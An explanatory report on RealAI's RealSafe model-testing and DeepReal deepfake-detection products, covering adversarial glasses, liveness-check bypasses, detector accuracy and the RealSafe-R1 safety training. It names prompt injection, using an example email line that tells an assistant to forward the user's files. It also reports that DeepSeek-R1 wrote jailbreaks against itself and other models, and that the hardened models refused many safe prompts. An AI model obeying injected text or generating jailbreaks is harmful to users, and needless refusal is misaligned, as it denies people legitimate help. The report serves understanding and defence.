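# RealAI's RealSafe and DeepReal: testing AI models for weaknesses and detecting deepfakes

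## What is RealAI, and what problems do its products address?

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that works on the security of artificial intelligence. It began in July 2018 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. Its two main security products are RealSafe and DeepReal. RealSafe is for organisations that build or run AI systems. It attacks a client's AI model to find its weaknesses, then hardens the model against them. DeepReal checks whether AI has made or altered an image, video or voice recording. RealAI intends it for organisations that must decide whether to trust such material, including banks checking customers' faces, internet regulators, police and courts.

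Most public information on both products, including the client numbers, the demonstrations and most of the performance figures, comes from the company or from press interviews with its staff.

### Ties to Tsinghua

In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) traces its founding to Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Chinese phrase it uses (依托…发起设立), which also appears in press reports, means roughly that the founders launched the company with the institute as their base. The phrase describes the company's origin but doesn't establish whether the university owns any of it. English-language coverage can add to the confusion. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) gives the institute's correct Chinese name alongside the English name of a different Tsinghua body, the Institute for AI Industry Research.

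Zhang Bo is the clearest personal link between RealAI and the Tsinghua institute. *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* (马, 2021), a report for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists Zhang as simultaneously a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, head of the institute and chief scientist of RealAI. Zhang also proposed "third-generation AI", meaning AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy, which the company has taken as its aim.

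According to a Tsinghua University staff page, chief executive Tian Tian earned a bachelor's degree there in 2013 and a doctorate in computer science in 2018, and worked at the technology companies Baidu and Ant Financial in between. The page then lists Tian in TSAIL, a research group at the institute, working with the machine-learning professor Zhu Jun. In 2018, the year RealAI began, Tian, Zhu and Zhang wrote a conference paper with two others on sorting data into groups with the help of crowd workers, so the company's chief executive and chief scientist were already research colleagues.

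It is unclear what post, if any, Zhu Jun has held at RealAI, and Zhu's online biography mentions none. The biography says that Zhang supervised Zhu's doctoral thesis, and a profile in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Information Sciences* pages names Zhu as deputy director of the institute. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists RealAI as a second affiliation, alongside Tsinghua, for both Zhu and Dong Yinpeng. Tsinghua University's *Alumni* list for Zhu's laboratory includes one 2018 master's graduate, Xiao Zihao, who now works at RealAI. People and research evidently move between the laboratory and the company.

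### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. RealAI displays several in its office showroom at Tsinghua Science Park, and *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (2026), an article on the Beijing Daily's news site, 京报网, describes two of them. One is a garment with a printed pattern that makes it hard for a security camera's person-detection software to pick out the wearer. The other is a pair of printed glasses with an algorithm-generated pattern that could get the wearer past the face recognition of more than ten phone models.

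Unlocking a phone with a face is an everyday example. The software receives the face as a grid of numbers, calculates how closely it matches the owner's, and opens the phone if the match passes a threshold. Training has tuned this calculation to give sensible results on ordinary faces, but it also returns results for grids that no ordinary face would produce. An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering the pattern on a pair of glasses, checking whether the match with the owner has improved, keeping the change if it has, and repeating. The final pattern looks like meaningless decoration to people nearby, but the phone opens for the attacker wearing it.

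京报网 does not identify the phones or say how often the glasses worked, so the exhibit shows that the trick is possible but not how likely it is to succeed.

Such attacks test a model's robustness, which is how well it keeps giving right answers when someone deliberately changes its inputs. Robustness differs from ordinary accuracy. A face recogniser may get almost every normal photograph right and still fail against the glasses, because a normal test set contains no inputs designed to defeat it. RealSafe tests models with such inputs before an attacker does.

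Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a version of the same problem with text. 北京青年报's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏* (2026), a short profile of RealAI in the Beijing Youth Daily, lists the injection of malicious instructions among the problems these models brought, along with bias, data leaks and hallucination (confident false statements). A typical injection is a line in an email that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's files. The assistant was asked to summarise the email, but it treats the line as an instruction.

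### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered to pass as real. 马's report counts voice imitation, face swaps and manipulated facial expressions as deepfakes. In a common case, a scammer imitates a relative's face and voice on a video call and asks for money urgently.

Such forgeries have become much easier to make. At a recent street event in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, passers-by could tap a photograph of a stranger and watch that face replace their own on screen. The founder of Hongshan Ruida, the security-training firm that ran the demonstration, told 京报网 that two or three years earlier a forger needed a lot of training footage, and viewers could see the flaws with the naked eye. Now one photograph and a written description are enough to produce a convincing video, and swapping a face during a live call is not hard either.

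Deepfakes can also defeat identity checks. When a bank verifies a customer through a phone camera, it has to confirm that the face is the customer's and that a living person is in front of the camera. The second step is called a liveness check. Criminals have got past face recognition by playing a synthetic video on a high-definition screen, according to 温's (2026) video report for the Beijing Youth Daily, *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人*.

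Yang Jinwei, who heads RealAI's content authentication department, described a more elaborate method to 京报网. Attackers modify a phone to bypass a liveness check that uses red, blue and green light, then feed in a swapped face. Yang said this had broken the face recognition of several commercial institutions, and that some gangs abroad package their tools for sale. Once a tool defeats one verification system, its buyers can attack every institution that bought the same system.

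Yang also cautioned that the face swap is only part of the crime. By the time criminals need a fake face, they already have the victim's identity document, phone number and bank card number. In many of the cases Yang knew of, the victim had also clicked on a link that installed a program for stealing verification codes. A deepfake detector can therefore stop one step in a longer fraud. RealAI sells such detectors and has little reason to play down their importance, so Yang's remark is more credible than most of what the company tells the press.

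### How the two problems differ

Adversarial examples deceive models, while deepfakes can deceive people as well as identity checks. A bank clerk would not mistake the wearer of the patterned glasses for the phone's owner, but might well accept a good deepfake of a customer.

The distinction between deepfakes and adversarial examples is slightly less clear for identity checks, since most of these are software too. But a deepfake gets through because it resembles the customer, while the glasses get through because of a flaw in how a particular model calculates. The remedies therefore differ. Against adversarial examples, engineers can try to repair the model or filter its inputs. They can't retrain a person on a video call, so the usual remedy for deepfakes is a separate model that judges whether the recording is genuine. An attacker may be able to get a fake past that model by adding the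 right small changes, which would leave DeepReal's customer with the problem that RealSafe addresses.

### The products from 2018 to 2026

RealAI released RealSafe in 2020. It launched DeepReal in July 2021 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, presenting it as a platform for checking images of many formats and qualities. In arguing for the product at the time, Tian emphasized risks to the state more than consumer fraud. 马 reported that Tian warned that forged images could make evidence unreliable for police and courts, and that governments could use them in disinformation campaigns against one another.

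RealAI's business extended beyond security. Its entry in Craft's company database, *RealAI*, lists security testing for AI systems, an "AI firewall" and fake-content detection, along with financial risk control and industrial equipment management. The entry gives a valuation of ¥2 billion on 9 July 2021, the second day of the Shanghai conference.

Large language models then changed what RealAI sold. In April 2024 the company announced a strategic investment from investors including the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Notrice reported that the money would speed up work on general AI security infrastructure and on bringing "secure and controllable" large models to market. By May 2025 RealAI was describing its technology in recruitment material as two foundations, one for the security of large models and one for detecting AI forgeries. It had also begun building large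 models for particular sectors. In the same material, RealAI listed government, finance, education and public security as its markets and claimed several hundred clients, including national ministries and state-owned enterprises. The client count has no outside confirmation.

RealAI's newest products and services date from 2026. In August, 北京青年报 described a "red-team model", which RealAI developed to attack mainstream large models and expose their faults. The company offers guardrails alongside it, which keep a language model's output within set rules. By November, RealAI was also building AI agents to help police with casework and giving internet regulators its opinion on suspicious recordings of news events.

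### Funding and the "AI security" label

In July 2026 RealAI completed two funding rounds in close succession, B1 and B2, which together raised several hundred million yuan. 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026) and 可 (2026), in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, name the same investors:

- Xinglian Capital (星连资本)
- a digital trade fund belonging to China Merchants Group
- Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲) and Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本)
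- Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投)
- a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni (水木清华校友种子基金)

Both reports indicate that there were others. Neither gives a valuation or the amount raised in each round. They share whole sentences, which suggests that both reporters worked from a company statement. The stated purpose of the money is to develop "secure and trustworthy" large-model systems and use them in industry. RealAI hopes this will open a new market, in which large models take on critical business tasks at scale.

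Tian now presents RealAI as an AI security company, which 北京青年报 contrasts with most AI firms, which compete on accuracy and on finding new uses. Tian describes detecting fake faces as one application of a broader technology. 温 quotes Tian as saying that safer and more controllable AI could help people with more complex decisions. Tian has also said that new security products will come as embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other machines) develops.

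RealAI's current business looks narrower than this. When 京报网 visited in November 2026, four months after the funding announcement, its reporter found that the company's core business was detecting AI forgeries for institutions. By that account, customers come mainly for deepfake detection, although the new funding is meant mainly for large models. The label "AI security" covers both, and outsiders can't tell from the total of several hundred clients how many bought RealSafe, DeepReal or a language model built for their sector.

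## How does RealSafe test and harden a model?

The name RealSafe refers to a free research library from 2020, a commercial platform that RealAI released that year, and a set of language models from 2025. The people behind them overlap, but a good result for one is not evidence about the others.

The library is the best documented. Dong, Fu and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020) because existing toolkits could not run all the tests they had planned. Six of the seven authors worked at Tsinghua, and the other, Xiao Zihao, worked at RealAI. The slides for the paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, present RealSafe as a research platform and mention no product.

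The library now appears to be called ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety). The 2020 paper links to a RealSafe page run by thu-ml, a Tsinghua machine-learning group, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group now offers *ARES 2.0* there and asks users to cite the same paper. An earlier ARES page from thu-ml lists 15 attacks and 16 defences, as the paper does for RealSafe. The renaming is an inference from this overlap. ARES 2.0 also tests object detectors, the kind of model that the patterned garment in RealAI's showroom fools.

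It is unclear whether the commercial platform runs any of the library's code. Dong and colleagues evaluated published research methods, so their figures show what this kind of testing can find, but not how well RealAI does it for a paying client.

### How a robustness test works

A test begins with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer, for example to avoid being recognised, or a particular wrong answer, for example to pass for a phone's owner. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the input. Dong and colleagues mostly capped the change to each colour value in an image. These values run from 0 to 255, and a typical budget in their tests was 8/255, so no value could change by more than 8. People rarely notice a change of that size.

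The tester then searches for the most damaging change within the budget. For an image x with the correct label y and a budget e, the task is to find the change d that

maximizes J(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e.

J is the model's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change. Testers usually can't solve this problem exactly, so each attack method approximates the solution. A tester who can see inside the model can calculate, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The simplest attack changes all the numbers at once, each in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each one.

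A toy example shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "owner" and a negative score means "stranger". The owner's photograph scores 0.6. An attacker then changes every input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier labels the owner a stranger.

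Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore handle ordinary camera noise well and still fail against a deliberate attack. In this example, any budget above 0.006 is enough to change the answer. Some attack methods search for the smallest change that succeeds instead of using a fixed budget.

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the model's structure and weights. Without that access, the attacker can build adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. The attacker can also send the target many altered inputs and learn from its replies, which may include confidence scores or only the final answer. A client can give a tester white-box access, so a commissioned test can be much harsher than any attack most outsiders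 could attempt.

Testers summarise the results in robustness curves. One curve plots accuracy, the share of test images the model labels correctly, against the perturbation budget. Another plots accuracy against the strength of the attack, counted in steps or queries. If one model's accuracy drops to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, an attacker has to work harder to break the second.

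### What the 2020 benchmark found

Dong and colleagues ran their 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for each of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They count all 16 as defence models, although two have no defence and were included for comparison. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each of five models labelled correctly, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack.

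| Model | No attack | White-box, one step | White-box, many steps | Transfer, many steps | Queries (NES) | Queries (NATTACK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| RSE (random noise) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
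| ADP (several varied models) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

The undefended model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero under attack. The most robust models in the study had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. The protection also carried over to attacks whose limit on altering an image was measured differently than in training.

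However, TRADES was about eight percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended model. The toy classifier suggests why. An attacker can shift its score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against attacks therefore shrinks the weights, including those on faint clues that help with ordinary images. Adversarial training also takes much more computing.

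Even the ranking of the two adversarially trained models depended on the budget. Against white-box attacks, TRADES did better at a budget of 0.05 and PGD-AT did better at 0.15. A vendor who reports a result at only one budget can pick the one that makes the product look best, which is a good reason to ask for results across the full range of budgets.

The choice of attack matters even more. ADP scored 56.0% against the one-step attack, level with PGD-AT, but only 2.4% against NATTACK, which works only by sending queries. RSE looked like the best defence in the table against NES, because its random answers make it hard for an attacker to learn from queries, but it scored only 23.5% against a white-box attack. The undefended model would have seemed about as safe as the adversarially trained ones in a test that used only transfer attacks.

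Dong and colleagues recall that defensive distillation, an earlier technique for making models robust, had also failed once researchers tried a stronger attack. Many later defences hid or scrambled the information that attackers use to decide how to change an input, but the weakness remained, and attackers who adapted their method to the defence found it. Dong and colleagues knowingly included several of these broken defences to see how they behaved under different kinds of attack.

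So a passed test shows that certain attacks failed within a certain budget, but it does not prove that no successful attack exists. Certified defences do offer a mathematical proof, but only for a stated budget and often with a large loss of accuracy. One of them, designed for a budget of 2/255, classified only 66.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, four times that budget, its accuracy under the many-step attack was 34.3%.

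### The patterned glasses

RealAI's best-known demonstration falls outside this kind of test. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reported that the company tried its patterned glasses on 20 phones and unlocked 19 within 15 minutes. Those 19 were Android phones from China's five leading brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The glasses failed only on an iPhone 11, possibly because Apple's system also measures the depth of a face, though Kang doesn't give a reason.

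The team also got past face recognition in some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in someone else's name. The glasses in RealAI's showroom probably come from this work.

The result comes from RealAI, and "19 of 20" refers to phones, not attempts. Kang doesn't report how many people wore the glasses or how many tries each phone took, so a phone that unlocked once after many failures may count the same as one that unlocked immediately.

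Independent testing gives some support to the broader point. The security firm IOActive (2022) tested five Android phones that relied on flat images of the face, and got past the face unlock on every one for at least one participant. Counting a phone as beaten after success with a single participant is also generous, and the test does not confirm that RealAI's glasses work. In April 2026, Aadeetya's *Face ID on these Android phones carry a major security risk* covered a new report that face unlock on Android phones was still easy to trick.

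Liveness checks give banks an additional defence. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) notes that models built to spot fake faces catch many of the adversarial examples aimed at face recognition. But an attacker can target both models, as the paper's title suggests. Kang does not say which checks the apps in RealAI's test used.

The glasses are a large, visible change to a small part of the face. A face recogniser could do very well on a curve measured with tiny changes across the whole image and still accept the person wearing the glasses. According to Kang, RealAI advised adding a module that looks for adversarial examples during authentication. The company also warned that its algorithm was hard to develop, but that the attack would become much easier if someone published the algorithm.

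### Red teaming and guardrails for language models

Testers evaluate a chatbot by collecting harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and counting how often the model complies. A disguised request that gets past the model's training is called a jailbreak. A perturbation budget makes little sense for a chatbot because an attacker can rewrite the entire request, and it doesn't matter if the change is obvious.

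Testers call this red teaming. 北京青年报 described RealAI's red-team model in August 2026 but gave no success rates for it and did not connect it with the RealSafe name. Three months later, 京报网 described similar tests, but their purpose was to learn how new models generate content so that RealAI could detect it. Some of the red teaming may therefore serve the deepfake detection business more than the clients who want a language model checked.

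RealAI's remedy is a guardrail, though 北京青年报 does not explain how the company's version works. According to 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026), most applications use a separate model to review the main model's inputs or outputs, which takes extra computing power. Waiting for a complete answer before checking it may make the warning too late, but checking more often uses even more computing power.

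The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows why developers want such filters. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as considerably safer with an external risk-control system attached. But anyone can download R1 for free and run it without that system.

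Outside researchers judged DeepSeek-R1 on its own more harshly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on other companies' models, much as adversarial images made for one classifier can fool others.

### RealSafe-R1

*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the protection inside the model. It retrains five smaller models that DeepSeek had made from R1's outputs, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three of the six authors list RealAI as an affiliation, and the final author, Dong Yinpeng, also led the 2020 benchmark.

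The researchers had noticed that R1 often identified a risk in its written reasoning and then complied anyway. They first considered giving it detailed safety policies, but it sometimes got around them by placing a dangerous request in a less restricted category. They settled on a simpler instruction to refuse clearly if the reasoning turned up an obvious legal or ethical problem. They gave R1 this instruction with a large set of harmful requests and threw away every answer without an explicit refusal. That left 10,000 answers to plain requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks.

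Zhang and colleagues then trained each smaller model once on all 15,000 examples, in batches of 128. That took fewer than 120 updates, which is very little training. Earlier safety training had often damaged reasoning, partly because it used short refusals unlike the long answers these models normally write. They hoped to avoid this damage by using text that R1 had written itself.

The models became much harder to misuse. On a test of 313 malicious requests, scored from 0 (no harmful help) to 1, the largest model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 after hardening. When the requests were disguised using two automated methods, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 with one and from 0.61 to 0.10 with the other. It did less well on 254 harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, fully complying with 31.8% of them, down from 49.8%.

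Results on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, show a drawback of the training. The safe prompts, many of which only sound dangerous, test for needless refusals. The table gives the percentage of each type that the models refused outright before and after the training, along with their scores on a coding test.

| Parameters | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Coding score |
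|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 12.0 → 10.2 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 34.3 → 30.7 |
| 8 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 33.1 → 30.1 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 51.8 → 50.0 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 53.0 → 52.4 |

Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe prompts "slight", but that doesn't seem to fit the 7-billion model, which refused nearly nine in ten after the training. Its refusal rate had been 27 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, but was only 9 points higher afterwards, so the model had mostly learned to refuse and had become worse at telling the two kinds apart. This gap also shrank for the 1.5-billion model. It grew considerably for the three larger models, from about 22 points to 62 for the largest.

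These rates would be lower in everyday use, because most questions there don't sound dangerous. Even so, the largest model refused a question about how best to carry out a risky plan, apparently because of the word "execute". The likely cause, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training data contained no harmless requests, only 15,000 examples that ended in a refusal.

SafeChain, a rival safety-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model, had the opposite problem of refusing too little. In the same tests, it refused only 0.4% of the safe prompts, but it also refused only 25.0% of the unsafe ones, hardly more than the original model did.

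The effect on reasoning was small, but the paper's title slightly overstates the result by claiming safety "without compromising reasoning capability". Coding scores fell at all five model sizes, by the equivalent of one to six problems out of 166. The overall averages look better because they include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which every model improved. The average for mathematics, science and coding alone fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points at four of the five sizes and rose by 1.2 points at 14 billion parameters.

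The team that built RealSafe-R1 also ran these tests, but it released the models for anyone to download and check. Anyone who downloads them can also retrain them, and DeepSeek had warned that further training could weaken the protections in a public model.

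## How does DeepReal spot a fake, and how accurate is it?

When RealAI launched DeepReal in July 2021, 马 reported that it was more than 99% accurate and took 30 milliseconds to check each frame of video. The accuracy figure covered academic datasets and online material from popular tools such as ZAO, a Chinese face-swapping app. In June 2023 Xiao Zihao, the RealAI co-author of the 2020 robustness benchmark, told the magazine 新民周刊 that the company's usual detection methods were 99.9% accurate on public datasets.

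At 30 milliseconds a frame, DeepReal could check about 33 frames a second, just enough to keep up with ordinary video. RealAI didn't state what hardware this takes.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because accuracy depends on the mix of genuine and fake items in the test. If a test has 99 genuine videos for every fake, a program that labels every video genuine will be 99% accurate without catching any fakes. RealAI gave no separate figures for fakes missed and genuine videos wrongly flagged, and did not name the datasets. Xiao ranked the company's accuracy in commercial use among the best in the industry, but gave no number.

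At the launch, RealAI vice president Tang Jiayu warned that detectors need constant upgrades because new forgery methods keep appearing and detection models have structural flaws.

### What the detector checks

Xiao described several methods to 新民周刊. The platform combines their results into an estimate of how likely it is that a recording is fake.

The most common way to detect deepfakes is to train a classifier on genuine and fake videos. Engineers label each video, then train a neural network to output a number between 0 (genuine) and 1 (fake). Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers don't specify what a forgery looks like, so the network can use any feature that separates the two groups. If one face-swapping program made most of the fakes, the network may learn little besides that program's quirks.

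Another method is to search for traces of image editing. A face swap usually replaces only part of the picture. The software has to fit the new face to the head, match its color to the surrounding skin and blend the edges, and this leaves patterns that a camera wouldn't produce. But a video generated entirely by AI has no pasted face, so there are no blended edges to find.

Detectors can also compare video frames. A real face changes smoothly as a person moves, but forgery software may draw a face slightly differently in each frame, making the skin flicker or the jaw shift against the neck.

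Finally, RealAI checks for implausible behavior, such as going a long time without blinking. Mao Shan of Hongshan Ruida, the security-training firm behind the street demonstration in Zhongguancun, showed 京报网 a similar flaw by holding a hand upright in front of a live face swap. The hand turned half transparent on screen, and the mouth and glasses frame seemed to float on top of it. Mao said this test works in most cases, although some expensive models might pass it. Forgers can fix such flaws once they know about them, and many fakes now blink. Xiao acknowledged in 2023 that traditional methods were becoming less effective as forgeries improved.

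### A detector that can be unsure

By 2026, RealAI had changed its detector so that it could answer "uncertain". Tian Tian explained why in 北京日报's *破解AI换脸把戏，他们用AI“见招拆招”* (2026), a reprint of a first-person article in the People's Daily. Tian compared traditional detectors to someone hunting criminals with a fixed book of mugshots. These detectors did reasonably well on known forgery techniques but much worse on new ones. For a time, Tian's team was always trying to catch up with the latest forgeries, and its early methods were not very accurate.

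Tian gave neither dates nor error rates for this period, but the account seems inconsistent with a detector that was 99% accurate on whatever forgers produced. The 2021 and 2023 figures more likely describe results on familiar material.

The team's solution was a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, but a Bayesian network has a probability distribution, meaning a range of plausible values with some more likely than others. To check a video, the software draws a value for every weight, which produces one complete version of the network, and records that version's answer. It then repeats the process with new draws and averages the answers:

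P(fake) ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here T is the number of draws, and each p is the probability of a fake according to one version of the network. The table shows how this might work for three invented videos with five draws each. The spread is the standard deviation of each video's five probabilities.

| Video | Five answers | Average | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Fake |
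| B | 0.03, 0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Genuine |
| C | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | Uncertain |

All the plausible versions fit the training data, so they tend to agree about videos that resemble it, but they may disagree about new kinds of video. Wide disagreement, as with video C, may therefore mean that the video comes from an unfamiliar generator. Tian also lists heavy rewriting and a mixture of human and AI work as possible causes.

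According to Tian, agreement means there is enough evidence for a verdict, which may be "fake" or "genuine". This fits the method better than 京报网's narrower description of agreement as strong evidence that an item is real.

RealAI also uses the disagreement in training. Its engineers focus more on items the detector classifies with low confidence than on easy ones. According to Tian, the improved model identifies more than 80% of synthetic data from new generation methods. Tian also says misjudgments are "effectively controlled" but gives no figure for them.

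The 80% figure is more believable than 99%, but the detector could still miss almost one new fake in five. "Synthetic data" may include text as well as faces, since Tian mentions both forged text and rewriting. Neither article uses the name DeepReal, so the figure may belong to a broader product.

DeepReal's reported accuracy also depends on how RealAI counts uncertain cases. Suppose a detector examines 100 new fakes, flags 60, passes 15 as genuine and is unsure about 25. Its detection rate is 60% if only the flagged fakes count as caught, 80% if the uncertain cases are left out, and 85% if they count as caught too.

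A Bayesian network can also be wrong with high confidence. All its versions learned from the same examples, so if a new generator's videos have none of the flaws they learned to spot, they may all classify those videos as genuine.

### How detectors do on unfamiliar fakes

There is no known independent test of DeepReal, although competition or certification results may exist. Outside researchers have tested how well many other detectors work on forgeries made by methods absent from their training data. The results give good reason to doubt that a high score on public datasets would carry over to new fakes.

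*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RedFace, a test collection with more than 60,000 fake images and 1,000 fake videos. Most earlier collections used methods from academic papers, but Shi and colleagues used nine commercial websites, reasoning that most people who make deepfakes would choose a ready-made service.

The researchers trained six detectors on older datasets and tested them on RedFace. The table shows each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

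| Detector | Original dataset | Wholly synthetic faces | Face swaps | Altered features | Transferred expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.9 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 71.1 |
| CViT | 91.0 | 53.9 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 67.3 |
| F3Net | 99.8 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 49.9 | 58.4 |
| GramNet | 77.0 | 83.3 | 53.2 | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| DIRE | 100.0 | 83.0 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 93.1 |
| UFD | 99.2 | 10.8 | 80.9 | 71.3 | 45.9 |

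Xception's accuracy was 98.8% on its original dataset, about what RealAI claimed for DeepReal, but 36.7% on RedFace's face swaps. UFD rated wholly synthetic faces as less suspicious than genuine photographs in about nine out of ten comparisons. DIRE performed best overall. Its designers built it to detect images from diffusion models, which many current image generators use, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the commercial sites use them too.

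The researchers made RedFace a hard test by choosing sites whose fakes people struggle to spot. Training a detector on RedFace helped in some cases, but image quality still mattered. After this training, DIRE scored 93.7% on lightly compressed images with altered features but 23.8% on heavily compressed ones. This is a problem for anyone checking a clip from social media, where files often lose quality as people share them.

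Detectors also performed poorly on Chinese material. 贝, 娄 and colleagues tested 16 detectors on a dataset of 434,727 samples of Chinese face video in *面向人脸视频防伪检测的大规模中文数据测评基准*. Accuracy stayed below 85% for detectors that used only the picture and below 70% for those that also used sound. When they tested detectors across different datasets, accuracy varied by 19.6% on average.

Videos from the newest generators are even harder to detect. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) tested ten earlier detectors on videos from Sora 2, an OpenAI video generator that can imitate a particular person. Their AUCs ranged from 27.3% to 71.3% and averaged 53.6%, little better than guessing. AltFreezing, which had averaged 90.3% on four older collections, had the lowest AUC on Sora 2.

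Shiohara and colleagues' own method scored 94.4%. They trained a model on genuine videos to predict facial expressions from speech, then adapted it to how a particular person talks. If the adapted model predicts the movements in a suspect video better than the general model does, the video is probably genuine. The training uses no forgeries, so the model can't become too dependent on the flaws of old ones.

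The Sora 2 test was small, with 36 genuine and 36 fake videos of three people, and the new method's score ranged from 84.7% to 100% depending on the person. The method also needs genuine videos of each person to learn from, and this test used 40 per person. That might suit a regulator checking a clip of a politician, but few banks have recordings of their customers talking. The method takes 25 seconds to analyze an eight-second clip, not counting the time needed to extract the face and sound data. At RealAI's stated speed, DeepReal would need about six seconds for the same clip.

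These studies don't cover DeepReal or RealAI's Bayesian detector, which may generalize better than the detectors they do cover. RealAI also tries to learn new forgery methods quickly. Yang Jinwei told 京报网 that a special team tracks new models and tools week by week. This should help, but a fake can still get through before the team catches up.

### Why most alarms can be false

Shiohara and colleagues' method had an AUC of 94.4% in detecting Sora 2 fakes. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fake videos above genuine ones, but 刘 (2026), in *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, misreported the figure as the method catching nearly 95% of the fakes. The share caught depends on the threshold the user chooses for counting a video as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos.

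Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank runs 100,000 face checks, of which 100 are fake. A detector with 99% sensitivity catches 99 of the fakes. If it also has 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 genuine checks, or 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other detectors, keeping the rate at one fake per 1,000 checks.

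| Fakes caught | Genuine customers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 7.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44.5% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth makes the share of correct alarms about five times as large, while missing far more fakes barely changes it. Tian's article gives the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate, so a bank couldn't use it to estimate how many honest customers the detector would stop. Even if Xiao's 99.9% applied equally to fakes and genuine items, half the alarms would be wrong at this rate of fakes.

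The same detector would be much more useful for recordings that someone already had reason to suspect. If half of them were fake, 99% of the alarms would be right.

### Banks, police and internet regulators

RealAI's customers therefore need different things from a detector. Xiao said in 2023 that the company's methods were stopping deepfake attacks during identity checks at some financial institutions. A bank has to check many people quickly, and most of them are honest, so false alarms are a major problem. It can reduce the harm by asking flagged customers for more proof of identity instead of refusing them.

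Police checking evidence and regulators checking news clips deal with fewer items and can have a person review each one. 京报网 describes RealAI's opinions to internet regulators as auxiliary judgments, which suggests that officials make the final decision. Xiao also mentioned finding livestreams that used AI likenesses of celebrities to sell goods. None of these accounts gives the number of fakes caught or missed in real use.

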